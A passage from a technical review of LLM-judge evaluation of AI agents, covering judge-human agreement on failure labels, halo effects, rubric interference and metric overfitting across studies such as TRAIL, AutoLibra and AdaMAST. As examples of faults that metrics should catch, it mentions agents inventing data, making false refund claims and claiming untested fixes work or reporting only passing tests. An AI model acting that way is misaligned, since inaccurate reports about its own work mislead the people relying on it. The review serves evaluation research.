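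Giving the agents access to supporting documents had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly change the failure rate, but it did change how the teams failed. Reasoning errors became less common, but teams more often failed to recover after one agent declined to answer, and more often overrode a correct minority. Teams overrode a correct minority in 11.4% of all three-agent debates and 17.7% of all seven-agent debates. This is another change that the overall failure rate conceals, and it suggests that larger teams could do better if they handled dissent and uncertainty well.

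Some of the change may occur simply because larger teams have more agents that can fail, even if no agent behaves differently. If each agent has a 10% chance of declining to answer, at least one declines in 27% of three-agent teams and 52% of seven-agent teams. The larger teams also included models that the smaller ones didn't, so some of the change may come from which models were in the team rather than how many. To separate the effects of team size and membership, an evaluator would have to run teams of three and seven copies of the same model on the same questions.

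## Can judges apply detailed labels reliably?

LLM judges usually agree with people about whether an answer is right, but they agree much less about what went wrong, and agreement varies widely between labels. Some of the disagreement comes from the judge's instructions and from the rules for choosing a single label. Evaluators can fix both without a better model.

### When half of the failures fit two labels

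The most detailed evidence comes from mathematical reasoning, not from agents that use tools. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, analysed 2,316 solutions to grade-school word problems, written by 12 language models in 11 languages. The problems came from only eight templates, with different numbers filled in. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of three kinds of failure:

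- **Compositional collapse:** the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
- **Reasoning drift:** the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads.
- **Format instability:** the output breaks a required format.

The judge found evidence for more than one of these in 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%). Nearly all of the overlaps combined collapse and drift, and a single mistake can fit both labels. For example, a model might note that a price changes after the tenth item, then charge the old price for all twenty. It has dropped a detail it had noted and made a late error after correct early steps.

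Beesetty wanted one label per failure, so a program went through the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first one with evidence. It tested for collapse first, and collapse came out as the most common failure in all 12 models. With drift first, drift became the most common in 11 of them. Six orders can give different results, and the shares range widely across them:

| Category | Lowest share of failures | Highest share of failures |
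|---|---|---|
| Compositional collapse | 26.4% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning drift | 14.9% | 64.7% |

None of the judge's findings changed between these orders. Both figures for collapse are correct, but they measure different things: 76.4% of failures had some evidence of collapse, and 26.4% had evidence of collapse and nothing else. The 50-point difference is the share of failures with evidence of both collapse and something else. Beesetty recommends reporting the share with any evidence, which doesn't depend on the order.

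Labels for agents overlap too. In one TRAIL trace, the model skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge. The annotators labelled that step as both drifting from the goal and not following an instruction, and Madvil and colleagues cite it as an example of ambiguous categories. TRAIL puts the first label under planning and the second under reasoning, so if only one label had been allowed, the annotators' choice would have determined which kind of problem the agent seemed to have.

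### Agreement on the answer but not the reason

To test the judge, Beesetty asked native speakers of all 11 languages to read 179 of the solutions. They decided whether each answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it (collapse). The judge and the native speakers agreed closely on correctness (kappa 0.932) but only slightly more than chance on collapse (kappa 0.093).

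The second figure covers the 142 solutions that the native speakers marked wrong:

| | People: collapse | People: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: no collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge and the people agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 solutions, or 50.7%. The judge found collapse in 66.2% of them and the people in 36.6%, so the agreement expected by chance is:

0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.457

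Kappa, with an extra decimal place, is therefore:

(0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

A judge that assigned the label at random, but equally often, would have done almost as well.

Either the label was too vague for anyone to apply, or the judge was applying it differently from people. A second group of native speakers relabelled the same 142 solutions without seeing the earlier labels, and marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two groups of people and below 0.1 between each group and the judge. People could apply the label fairly consistently, so the problem was the judge or its instructions.

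The instructions for the judge and for people differed in four ways. The judge's definition included details that the model had invented as well as those it had noticed. The judge had to search every solution for every kind of failure, whereas people answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had already marked wrong. Only the people saw an example, and the judge was explicitly told to grade against the reference answer.

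Beesetty then gave the same model the human instructions, word for word. Its kappa with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the two groups. It also found collapse about as often as people did.

These figures cover the 106 solutions on which the judge and both groups gave a definite answer. The new instructions let the judge answer "unclear", which removed some hard cases, but that doesn't explain the improvement because both kappas cover the same solutions. The experiment doesn't show which of the four differences mattered most. Everyone who used the human instructions also saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because they shared a narrow reading of the label. Still, giving people and judges the same instructions takes almost no effort, and here it made more difference than most changes of model could.

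### A fault in the test

Across the 142 solutions, the original judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as people did. A bad translation caused much of the excess. Two of the problems involve the share of puppies that have spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out "with spots". The reference answer is 89% (801 out of 900), while the mistranslated text supports only 11% (99 out of 900).

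Models that followed the Bengali text answered 11%, and the judge usually recorded this as dropping a detail. The judge found collapse in 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to these problems, while the two groups of people found it in 4 and 8. Leaving out both problems in every language lowers the judge's excess from 1.81 to 1.17 times the human rate. But kappa rises only to 0.180, so the translation explains more of the difference in rates than of the disagreement about individual solutions.

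An agent benchmark can mislead a judge in the same way, for example when a simulated customer hangs up before the agent can make the booking. Beesetty found the mistranslation by grouping the disagreements by language and reading the problems where the disagreements were concentrated. An evaluator could group disagreements about agents by task or tool.

### People and judges on agent runs

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents. The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, labels failed runs on reasoning tasks with 17 error codes, which include repeating the same action without progress, ignoring a tool's output and checking an answer with a faulty method. A run can have several codes, but the judge has to cite evidence for each one. Two people also labelled a sample of runs, of which 42 remained after the team removed unsuitable cases. A yes-or-no decision on each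 code for each run gives 42 × 17 = 714 decisions.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 86.8% | 0.472 |
| Judge with each person, averaged | 88.0% | 0.538 |

The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results aren't evidence that the judge was better. Matching human agreement is also a modest standard here, because most codes don't apply to most runs and the two people would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

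The average also combines the judge's agreement with one annotator, on 91.5% of decisions, and with the other, on 84.5%. The judge flagged only 55% of the errors that the second annotator had marked. A third person would have to read the disputed cases to find out whether the judge missed many errors or that annotator marked too many. Like MAST's single kappa, the published figures pool all the labels, so a label that the judge applies badly could go unnoticed. The risk is greater for detailed labels, on which annotators of the multi-agent debates agreed less than on parent categories.

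Zhou and colleagues also tested labels for what each step does, such as planning, reasoning, using a tool or verifying a result. Three annotators labelled 60 short passages without seeing the judge's answers. The judge matched the majority label 90.9% of the time, but it matched individual annotators only 76.0% of the time, and the annotators matched each other only 63.2% of the time.

The majority figure of 90.9% is higher partly because it leaves out five passages without a majority, and partly because a majority vote removes individual slips. It is a reasonable measure of the judge but a poor measure of how clear the labels are, because it doesn't show that two people reading the same passage often disagree.

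### Good averages can hide unusable labels

Agreement can vary widely within one taxonomy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) studied how language models reason after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Like Beesetty, it examined written reasoning rather than agent runs. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B sorted 30,000 outputs into six categories. Two people labelled 300 outputs to test the categories, and a second LLM judge labelled a separate sample of 600 to test the first judge.

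| Category | Kappa between people | Agreement between judges | Outputs in judge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.852 | 90.3% | 227 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 0.723 | 82.2% | 73 |
| Skips required steps | 1.000 | 80.6% | 155 |
| Accepts a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% | 85 |
| Continues past the right result | 1.000 | 7.7% | 13 |
| One early error spreads | 1.000 | 0% | 36 |

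Overall agreement between the judges was 71.3%, even though they never agreed on the last category. The overall kappa between people was 0.906.

In the table, the judges did worst on categories where people agreed perfectly, so clear human agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge can apply a label. People disagreed only about whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was complete, and the judges were fairly consistent on that. This doesn't seem to fit Oladri and colleagues' claim that the judges had trouble where expected, with subtle categories, and that this mirrors the human result. The perfect human scores may also rest on few cases, since a category that makes up 36 of 600 outputs would appear about 18 times in a similar sample of 300.

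The weak labels affect one of the paper's main findings. After the strongest quantization, the share of a small model's wrong answers in which one early error spread fell from 15.8% to nearly zero, while the share that skipped required steps rose from 44% to 78%. The same judge labelled the outputs before and after quantization, so the outputs probably changed in some way. But a second judge confirmed none of the spreading-error labels in the test sample, so it is unclear what the fall represents. Oladri and colleagues warn that this category and the one for continuing past the right result are less reliable than the others.

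### Finding errors in long traces

To help a developer fix an agent, a judge often has to find the faulty step as well as name the fault. TRAIL is the main test of both skills. In 2025, the strongest judge originally tested, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a whole trace at once and listed the errors. It got both the step and the label right for only 18% of the errors it reported on research questions and 5% of those it reported on bug-fixing tasks.

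Madvil and colleagues repeated this test with newer models in May 2026 and compared them with their own method, which judges steps separately.

| Judge | Research: right step | Research: right step and label | Bug fixing: right step | Bug fixing: right step and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, whole trace (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
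| GPT-5.4, separate steps | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

The newer model did no better than the old one when it read a whole trace, but much better when it judged steps separately. The main difficulty was connecting an error to a step. The model had some success at naming the kinds of error in a trace, with F1 scores for categories of 0.43 on research questions and 0.50 on bug fixing when it read the whole trace, and 0.55 and 0.70 when it judged steps separately. AdaMAST's panel of models had a different weakness on the same traces, as it agreed with the experts far more on broad categories than on the 20 leaf labels.

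In the separate-step method, GPT-5.4 rates each model call on criteria such as following instructions and sound reasoning, and each tool call on whether it did its job. It also rates the whole run for problems that can't be seen in any single step, such as pointless repetition. Another model call then converts the poor ratings into TRAIL's labels.

One agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video but invented them. Rating each step separately revealed a badly formed tool call, while rating the whole run revealed irrelevant search results and repeated failing calls. Both methods revealed the invented figures. Splitting a trace into steps therefore works best when a judge also reviews the whole trace. Splitting also avoids the limit on how much text a model can read, which forced the whole-trace GPT-5.4 judge to leave out 23% of the bug-fixing traces.

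These results probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that was testing its own framework. Their accuracy measures also count only the errors that a judge reports:

accuracy = reported errors that match an expert label / all reported errors

A judge that reported one obvious error per trace and missed everything else could score 100%. A judge that flagged every step would get the step right about 29% of the time over the whole dataset, because 575 of the 1,987 steps contain an error. The whole-trace GPT-5.4 judge did no better than that on research questions.

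Errors in the expert labels also limit the test. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators sometimes marked the error on the model call that wrote the arguments and sometimes on the tool call that failed. A judge that always chose the model call would be consistent, and arguably right, but would be marked wrong on TRAIL wherever the annotators had chosen the tool call.

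### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when one impression influences a judge's scores on several metrics. A judge that notices a false claim about a refund might also mark the agent down for its search terms and its use of tools, even if both were fine. This undermines the purpose of detailed metrics, because a developer would see three weaknesses instead of one and might spend time improving searches that already worked.

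Scores can rise and fall together because the behaviours they measure do, so correlation alone is not enough to show halo. If a booking system is down, an agent may repeat the same call and then stop early, so a perfect judge would often find both faults in the same run. Capable agents also tend to do several things well.

An experiment by Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how little such correlations reveal about a judge. Zhu constructed short science answers that each contained some of ten required points, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged them. A standard statistic, KR-20, measures how strongly a set of yes-or-no items go together. For K items with an average correlation of r, it is roughly:

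KR-20 ≈ K × r / [1 + (K − 1) × r]

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, this gives 0.98 / 1.882, or 0.52. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it did not reflect the errors in 4.7% of the judge's verdicts. The items correlated mostly because some answers contained more of the points than others. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

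To measure halo, evaluators first have to remove the correlation between scores that comes from the work itself. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) attempted this for student essays in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and tests fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. A statistical model predicted each score from essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty. Sunkavalli then correlated the parts of the scores that the model didn't predict. If a judge that scores an essay unexpectedly high on one skill also tends to do so on the others, halo is a likely reason.

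The average leftover correlation was 0.26 for the LLM judges and 0.15 for trained people. The difference just exceeded the planned threshold of 0.10, suggesting that the judges had more halo. However, the people had scored different essays, in English, on different skills. Sunkavalli therefore had LLM judges score two sets of those essays on the skills the people had scored, and the result reversed.

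| English essays | LLM judges, median | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the question as open, because the second comparison wasn't pre-registered and the halo measure is unstable. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges. Halo scores therefore can't be compared across studies. There is still no good evidence that LLM judges are more prone to halo than trained people, and none of this work measured halo in agent runs.

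### Judging criteria one at a time

An obvious way to reduce halo is to send the judge a separate request for each criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the problem "rubric interference": the verdict on one criterion changes depending on which others are in the prompt. An ideal judge would satisfy this condition for any two rubrics, R and R′, that both contain criterion r:

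verdict on r when judged with R = verdict on r when judged with R′

Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper judges score each skill in a separate request, again outside the pre-registered plan. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Because the essays were the same, this is better evidence that scoring the skills together had caused some of the correlation.

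Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make each verdict more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three LLM judges on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. The paper's main conclusions were the same in both modes. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

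The judges also shared mistakes with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLM verdicts repeated its wrong answer when the judges assessed one criterion at a time, and 97% did when they assessed whole rubrics. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have repeated it. Judging each criterion in a separate request therefore can't remove a misreading that the judges share, although it can stop one criterion from influencing another.

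Checking an LLM judge against a second LLM is a poor substitute for checking it against people. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the original judge on the collapse label with a kappa of 0.333, but its kappa with each group of people was below 0.1. An evaluator who compared only the two models would have concluded that the label was hard to apply but usable, and would have missed that both models applied it differently from people.

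Judging each criterion in a separate request cost about 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once for two of the three judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. The increase could be much larger for agents, because every request has to repeat the trajectory, which can be far longer than an essay. A cheaper option is to judge a sample of runs both ways and use separate requests only for the criteria whose verdicts change.

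### Which checks catch which problems

No single check catches all of these problems, and a judge can pass one while failing another.

| Problem | Check that catches it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A failure fits several labels | Allow multiple labels and count the overlaps | Labels that are simply wrong |
| The order of tests decides the ranking | Repeat the assignment in every order | Errors in the judge's evidence |
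| The judge reads a label differently from people | Have two people and the judge label the same runs | Faults that none of them notice |
| A bad label hides in a good average | Calculate error rates for each label | Errors on labels too rare to appear in the sample |
| One criterion influences another | Compare separate and joint verdicts | Errors that occur both ways |

The first two checks need no new human labels, and the second can reuse the judge's existing verdicts. The human sample takes more work but is the only way to tell a vague label from a badly instructed judge. Two people need to label each run, because with only one, Beesetty would have wrongly concluded that the label was vague.

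The sample also has to include difficult cases. When labels for only six of the 11 languages had arrived, the judge and the native speakers found collapse at almost the same rate, 62% and 59%. The models did best on those six languages, and the large gap appeared only with the others. Kappa was already low, at 0.280, so the judge and the speakers disagreed about which solutions had collapsed even though their overall rates were similar.

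For each label, evaluators should report two error rates:

false-accept rate = cases where the judge wrongly applies the label / cases where it doesn't apply

false-reject rate = cases where the judge wrongly withholds the label / cases where it applies

In Zhu's experiment, the judge credited 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient. The overall error rate of 4.7% doesn't show this. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a better use of time than rewriting the whole checklist.

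These checks apply only to the version of the judge tested. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A company that changed its judge and its agent at the same time could easily mistake such a shift for a worse agent. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the audit, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

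## When is a metric overfitted to its dataset?

People and judges may apply a label in the same way on one set of runs, yet find it of little use on the next. Metric overfitting means that a metric fits the trajectories it was derived from better than it fits new ones. For any measure of a metric's quality, such as coverage or agreement with human labels:

overfitting gap = quality on the source runs − quality on new runs

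The gap depends on which new runs the evaluator plans to use the metric on. For example, the definition of a false claim in the first section worked on bookings but not on refunds, which is a problem only if someone plans to use it on refunds.

### Narrow or overfitted?

Suppose an airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets. The metric "refuses to change a basic economy ticket" is useless for a coding agent, but it isn't overfitted as long as it works on this airline's future conversations. Now suppose the agent refused within three messages in every good run in the sample, and the metric's definition includes this limit. This metric is overfitted because the few sampled conversations happened to be short, and it will penalise an agent that correctly refuses in its fifth message.

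A judge can mark a narrow metric as not applicable to a new run, which lowers coverage but doesn't produce a false result. An overfitted metric still seems to apply, so the judge gives wrong ratings that nobody has an obvious reason to doubt.

*AutoLibra*'s metrics tended to get narrower in later rounds. On web tasks, the first round produced "Navigation Accuracy" and "Search Term Accuracy", and later rounds added "Map Search Efficiency" and "Wish Cart Accuracy". In MiniHack, the last addition was "Giant Rats Encounter Handling", which suits a developer working on that one type of task. A metric such as "retreats to where enemies can attack only one at a time" would cover other monsters too, which would suit someone who wants to know how the agent handles danger in general.

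A metric with a general name can also have a narrow definition. AdaMAST's criteria for Terminal-Bench include "Output Format Alignment", which Cemri and colleagues describe as catching errors in the capitalisation of column names. Anyone who chose metrics by name could easily mistake it for a general check.

### Examples copied from the source runs

*AutoLibra* gives the judge lists of good and bad behaviours taken from the source runs. For one Baba-Is-AI metric, on how well the agent coordinates subtasks, the good behaviours include getting closer to the door by "moving left and down as needed", and the bad behaviours include repeated upward moves that achieve little. On a map with the door at the top right, moving left and down would be a mistake, and repeated upward moves might be correct.

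A judge that follows the metric's general definition will probably ignore the directions. But removing the examples lowered coverage by up to 30%, so they clearly influence the judge. They might help by clarifying a vague definition, which is legitimate, or by describing the source runs so closely that the judge recognises them. Coverage on held-out runs can help distinguish these explanations, because the examples don't come from those runs.

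### Picking the best of many candidates

*AutoLibra* generates 20 candidate sets of metrics and selects one by its coverage and redundancy. Even if all the candidates were equally good, some would score higher by luck. Suppose each set has a true coverage of 80%, measured on 120 aspects. The standard error is then:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 120) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

If the errors were independent, the best of 20 sets would score about 87% on average. The real bias would be smaller, because all the sets are scored on the same comments and so share much of their error. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't report the winning score as that set's coverage on new runs.

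The risk of overfitting is greater when there are many candidate metrics and few ratings. For travel plans, *AutoMetrics* had only 37 rated examples for fitting its metrics. The rank correlation with human ratings on development data was 0.433 with newly generated metrics alone, but 0.329 when the method could also choose from its bank of existing metrics. *AutoMetrics* attributes the drop to unsuitable metrics, which can match a small set of ratings by chance.

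This is easy to believe, because 19 of the existing metrics can score text without a reference answer. Even if these 19 were independent of each other and unrelated to the ratings, the strongest correlation between any of them and the ratings on 37 examples would typically be about 0.35, positive or negative. *AutoMetrics* therefore uses only generated metrics by default when it has fewer than 80 ratings. This reduces the number of bad candidates, but a generated metric can still correlate with the ratings by chance.

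### Reusing the same test

Held-out runs lose their value if an evaluator keeps changing the metrics in response to the results. Even an evaluator who never reads the runs will gradually overfit the metrics to them by keeping the changes that raise the score.

A poor taxonomy can also pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. AdaMAST's agreement check gives a draft taxonomy up to five rounds to pass, with five runs per round. Suppose a poor taxonomy has a 20% chance of passing each round, and the edits between rounds don't improve it. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Using fresh runs in each round doesn't remove this problem, so a taxonomy that passes on its fifth attempt needs one more test.

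In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" for adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence which analyses people try next. The analyst works freely with one set of data but can query the held-out set only through a program:

1. The analyst submits a metric, and the program scores it on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the score on the working data. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
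3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data.

For example, with a threshold of about four points, the check would return 84% for a metric set with 84% coverage on the working data and 82% on the held-out data. For a revised set with 90% and 79%, it would return a figure near 79%, which reveals the overfitting but little about individual runs.

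The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single run, so the method works best with thousands of held-out runs. With only 20, the noise would hide most real differences. A team with so few runs should use them once and then collect more.

### Five tests of increasing difficulty

A metric can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. The table shows five tests, from easiest to hardest, applied to a hypothetical metric for false refund claims that was derived from one airline agent's runs. The order is approximate because a new task can differ more from the source runs than a new agent does.

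| Test | What changes | How the metric might fail |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same tasks | The agent's choices on each attempt | It looks for a phrase from one run |
| New tasks | The requests and the tools they need | It checks only refunds to credit cards |
| New agents | The model, instructions and style | It expects the claim in the last message |
| New domains | The subject and what counts as evidence | It looks for a payment record after a software repair |
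| Later versions of the agent | The agent's habits and remaining faults | The agent now makes vaguer false claims |

### AutoLibra's held-out runs

Zhu and colleagues held out a random 20% of the runs in each dataset and found that coverage was less than 5% worse on the held-out runs than on the source runs. The drop should have been much larger if the examples had helped mainly by letting the judge recognise the source runs, so most of the examples' benefit seems to carry over to new runs.

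The estimate is imprecise for any one dataset. Three of the four datasets had 20 held-out runs each, with perhaps 30 aspects per dataset, so at 88% coverage the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The four datasets together had about 100 held-out runs, which makes a large average drop unlikely.

This result holds on a random split, which is the easiest test. A random split usually leaves the same websites, agents and commenters on both sides, so it provides little evidence about how a metric would perform on a new website or another company's agent. Random splits are especially weak when agents repeat tasks. The τ-bench case study in *AutoMetrics* used eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. If an evaluator held out a random 20% of those 200 runs, the chance of holding out all eight attempts at a given task would be 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. Almost every held-out run would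 therefore repeat a task used to develop the metrics. *AutoMetrics* instead kept another 25 tasks for evaluating the agent.

### AdaMAST on unseen task categories

Cemri and colleagues tested whether AdaMAST's codes help a judge choose between completed runs of unfamiliar tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks in categories such as security and data science, with five recorded attempts at each. For each task, the judge has to pick a successful attempt without seeing which ones passed.

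In a five-fold check, Cemri and colleagues divided the tasks into five parts, induced a taxonomy from four of them and used it to choose attempts in the remaining part, which contained unseen task categories. They repeated this for each part. For two of the three agents, accuracy was at least as high as with a taxonomy induced from all the tasks. The third agent was already close to the highest possible score. They don't give the figures, and they describe the check as a test of robustness, not as confirmation.

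This appears to pass the test on new tasks, but the choice of codes mattered little in the wrong-domain ablation, which replaced the Terminal-Bench taxonomy with taxonomies from other subjects. For the two agents with room for improvement, the table gives the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt succeeded.

| Source of the failure codes | Terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No codes, average single attempt | 61.8% | 57.5% |
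| Terminal-Bench | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Competitive programming | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Science and engineering questions | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| MAST's fixed list | 68.5% | 69.0% |

Codes from competition mathematics worked as well for choosing terminal runs as codes from Terminal-Bench did, given that one task accounts for about one percentage point. This is probably because the method also uses 20 simple features, such as run length and the number of retries, and learns which features to rely on. When Cemri and colleagues cut the Terminal-Bench list from 44 codes to five, accuracy for Terminus-2 stayed at 73.0%, and most of the features the method selected were simple counts.

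The five-fold check uses the same kind of selection, so it can't show that the codes themselves work on new tasks. An overfitted list of codes could pass if the result depends mostly on the counts. A better check would compare the judge's labels with human labels on the unseen categories, one code at a time.

In another wrong-domain experiment, AdaMAST's codes served as feedback for redesigning a team of agents. The team answered 37.8% of science and engineering questions correctly with matched codes, 35.6% with codes from a mathematics benchmark and 33.3% with codes from competitive programming. This order is consistent with local detail helping, but on a set of 40 questions, matched codes led the mathematics codes by only about one question and the programming codes by about two.

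### Other agents on the same tasks

Cemri and colleagues derived separate lists of failure codes for two bug-fixing agents, with 30 codes for SWE-agent and 32 for Claude Code. Claude Code's list divides failures by phase of work (planning, editing and verifying) because Claude Code works as a single agent. Applying each list to the other agent's runs would test whether the codes describe bug fixing in general or only one agent's behaviour, but Cemri and colleagues don't report doing this.

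They applied their final OlympiadBench list to agent systems that had not been used to produce it. But a language model assigned those labels and nobody compared them with human ones, so this did not test the list.

### What low overlap between domains means

Cemri and colleagues compared taxonomies from six domains to see whether each domain needs different codes: competitive programming, command-line tasks, science questions, mathematics, reading with arithmetic, and a simulated marketplace. They measured the overlap between two taxonomies with the Jaccard score, which is the number of codes in both divided by the number in either.

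Suppose a booking agent's list of codes contains "false refund claim", "wrong fare quoted", "repeated call" and "bad output format". A coding agent's list contains "says an untested fix works", "reports only the tests that passed", "repeated call" and "bad output format". The lists share two of six different codes, so their overlap is 0.33. If we replace the codes with broad families, both lists reduce to misreporting, repetition and formatting, and the overlap is 1.

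The average overlap between pairs of domains was 0.14 for detailed codes and 0.50 for broad families. Even with an overlap of 0.14, about a quarter of each domain's codes can recur in the other. For example, two lists of 16 codes that share four have an overlap of 4/28, or 0.14.

The lists also differ in length, from 13 codes to 44, which limits how much they can overlap. Even if the shorter list in each pair were contained in the longer one, the average overlap would be only about 0.64.

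Cemri and colleagues take the low figure as evidence that each domain needs its own codes. They argue that if a fixed checklist were enough, induction would keep producing the same codes. Some codes are clearly specific to one domain. An agent answering physics questions can violate a physical law, and an agent in a marketplace can negotiate badly, but neither code would help much in the other domain.

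However, this argument assumes that repeating induction within one domain would produce the same codes. If the wording of the codes and the divisions between them change with every sample of runs, two lists will overlap little even when they come from the same domain. Lists induced from 5, 10, 20 and 40 runs on the mathematics benchmark contained 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes, which suggests such instability. Even if the longest list included every code on the shortest, their overlap would be only 13/21, or 0.62.

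The overlap of 0.50 for broad families is also inconclusive, because lists drawn from a small set of families overlap by chance. If there were eight families and each domain's list contained five chosen at random, the average overlap would be about 0.47.

The most direct way to tell the two readings apart is to repeat the induction on several fresh samples from one domain, with the same number of runs each time. If the overlap within a domain were 0.80, the 0.14 between domains would be strong evidence that the domains really differ. If it were 0.20, most of the apparent differences would come from an unstable vocabulary.

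The comparison should match codes by the runs they apply to as well as by name. SWE-agent's list includes "unclean patch contents" and Claude Code's includes "overbroad patch footprint". These may be different faults or the same fault under two names, and applying both codes to the same runs would help show which.

Low overlap may well have both causes. But even a stable local code isn't necessarily useful, and the wrong-domain experiments give little evidence that AdaMAST's local codes improve results.

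### Induced criteria on other datasets

The clearest test of frozen criteria on other data concerns language-model responses, not agent runs. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses a language model to write small programs that judge responses. The researchers produced a set of programs for each of five datasets, then applied each set unchanged to the other four. Across these 20 transfers, accuracy was on average 1.6 percentage points lower than with programs written for the target dataset, and 15 of the 20 were within two points.

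Programs from the Preference-700K dataset lost 3.7 points on average and 6.9 in the worst case, while programs from the other four datasets lost about one point on average. The researchers suggest that the Preference-700K programs contain more criteria specific to their source.

For each new dataset, the researchers used labelled examples to reset the programs' thresholds and choose which programs to keep, so the result suggests that criteria can be reused after some recalibration. Transfer may be harder for agents, because a change of tools or instructions can alter what a fault looks like in the log.

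Some other tests described as generalisation show whether a method for producing metrics works in a new domain, not whether an existing metric does. *AutoMetrics* calls product descriptions, code suggestions and travel plans "out-of-distribution" because none of the metrics in its bank were designed for those tasks. But it generates and fits new metrics for each task, so its results don't show that a metric made for product descriptions would work on travel plans.

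*GenRubric* (2026) trains models to write rubrics, then tests them on professional fields absent from their training. Training brought the rankings produced by the models' rubrics closer to those produced by expert rubrics. This is good evidence that the skill of writing rubrics transfers, but the rubrics are again new, so the test doesn't show whether an existing rubric would transfer.

A separate test is whether the metric still works with a different judge. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses one fixed bank of rubrics with the original judge and four others. The judges' average accuracy on a benchmark of responses was 80.6% with the rubrics and 57.4% without them. In *EvoLM* (2026), rubrics from a model trained with one small judge also helped three other judges. On one benchmark, however, the gain was 22.7 points for a judge from the same model family and only 3.4 points for one from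 another family.

These results are compatible with the finding in *AutoMetrics* that metrics perform worse with a different judge model. The later studies compare different rubrics under the same new judge, and a rubric can lose accuracy when the judge changes but still be better than the alternatives.

### Later versions of an agent

A metric can also become outdated as the agent changes. The 12 AdaMAST codes may have stopped appearing during the redesign of the mathematics team because the agents improved or because AdaMAST revised its list, as an earlier section explains. The codes may also have failed to match the same errors in a new form, which is the only one of these explanations that would be overfitting.

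Evaluators can tell these cases apart by freezing the old list and having people label failures in the new version's runs. If people still find the old faults and the judge doesn't, the metric has failed. If neither finds them, the agent has probably improved. To check that the judge could still detect a fault, evaluators can insert it into a copy of a new run, for example by changing a tool result so that a true statement about a refund becomes false.

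*AutoLibra* and AdaMAST both revise their metrics as agents change. This keeps the metrics relevant, but high coverage after a revision doesn't show that the old metrics would still have worked. Zhu and colleagues could test this by applying the first round's metrics, unchanged, to the comments from the last round.

### A protocol for testing a metric set

The following protocol keeps the different causes of overfitting apart. The numbers assume 200 runs, with four attempts at each of 50 tasks.

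1. Write down which agents, tasks and domains each metric is meant to cover. A metric for one airline's rules needs to pass only on that airline's runs.
2. Split the data by task before anyone reads the runs: for example, 30 tasks for induction, 10 for choosing between metric sets and 10 for the final test. If the metrics should work on new websites or tools, keep some of those out of the first two groups as well.
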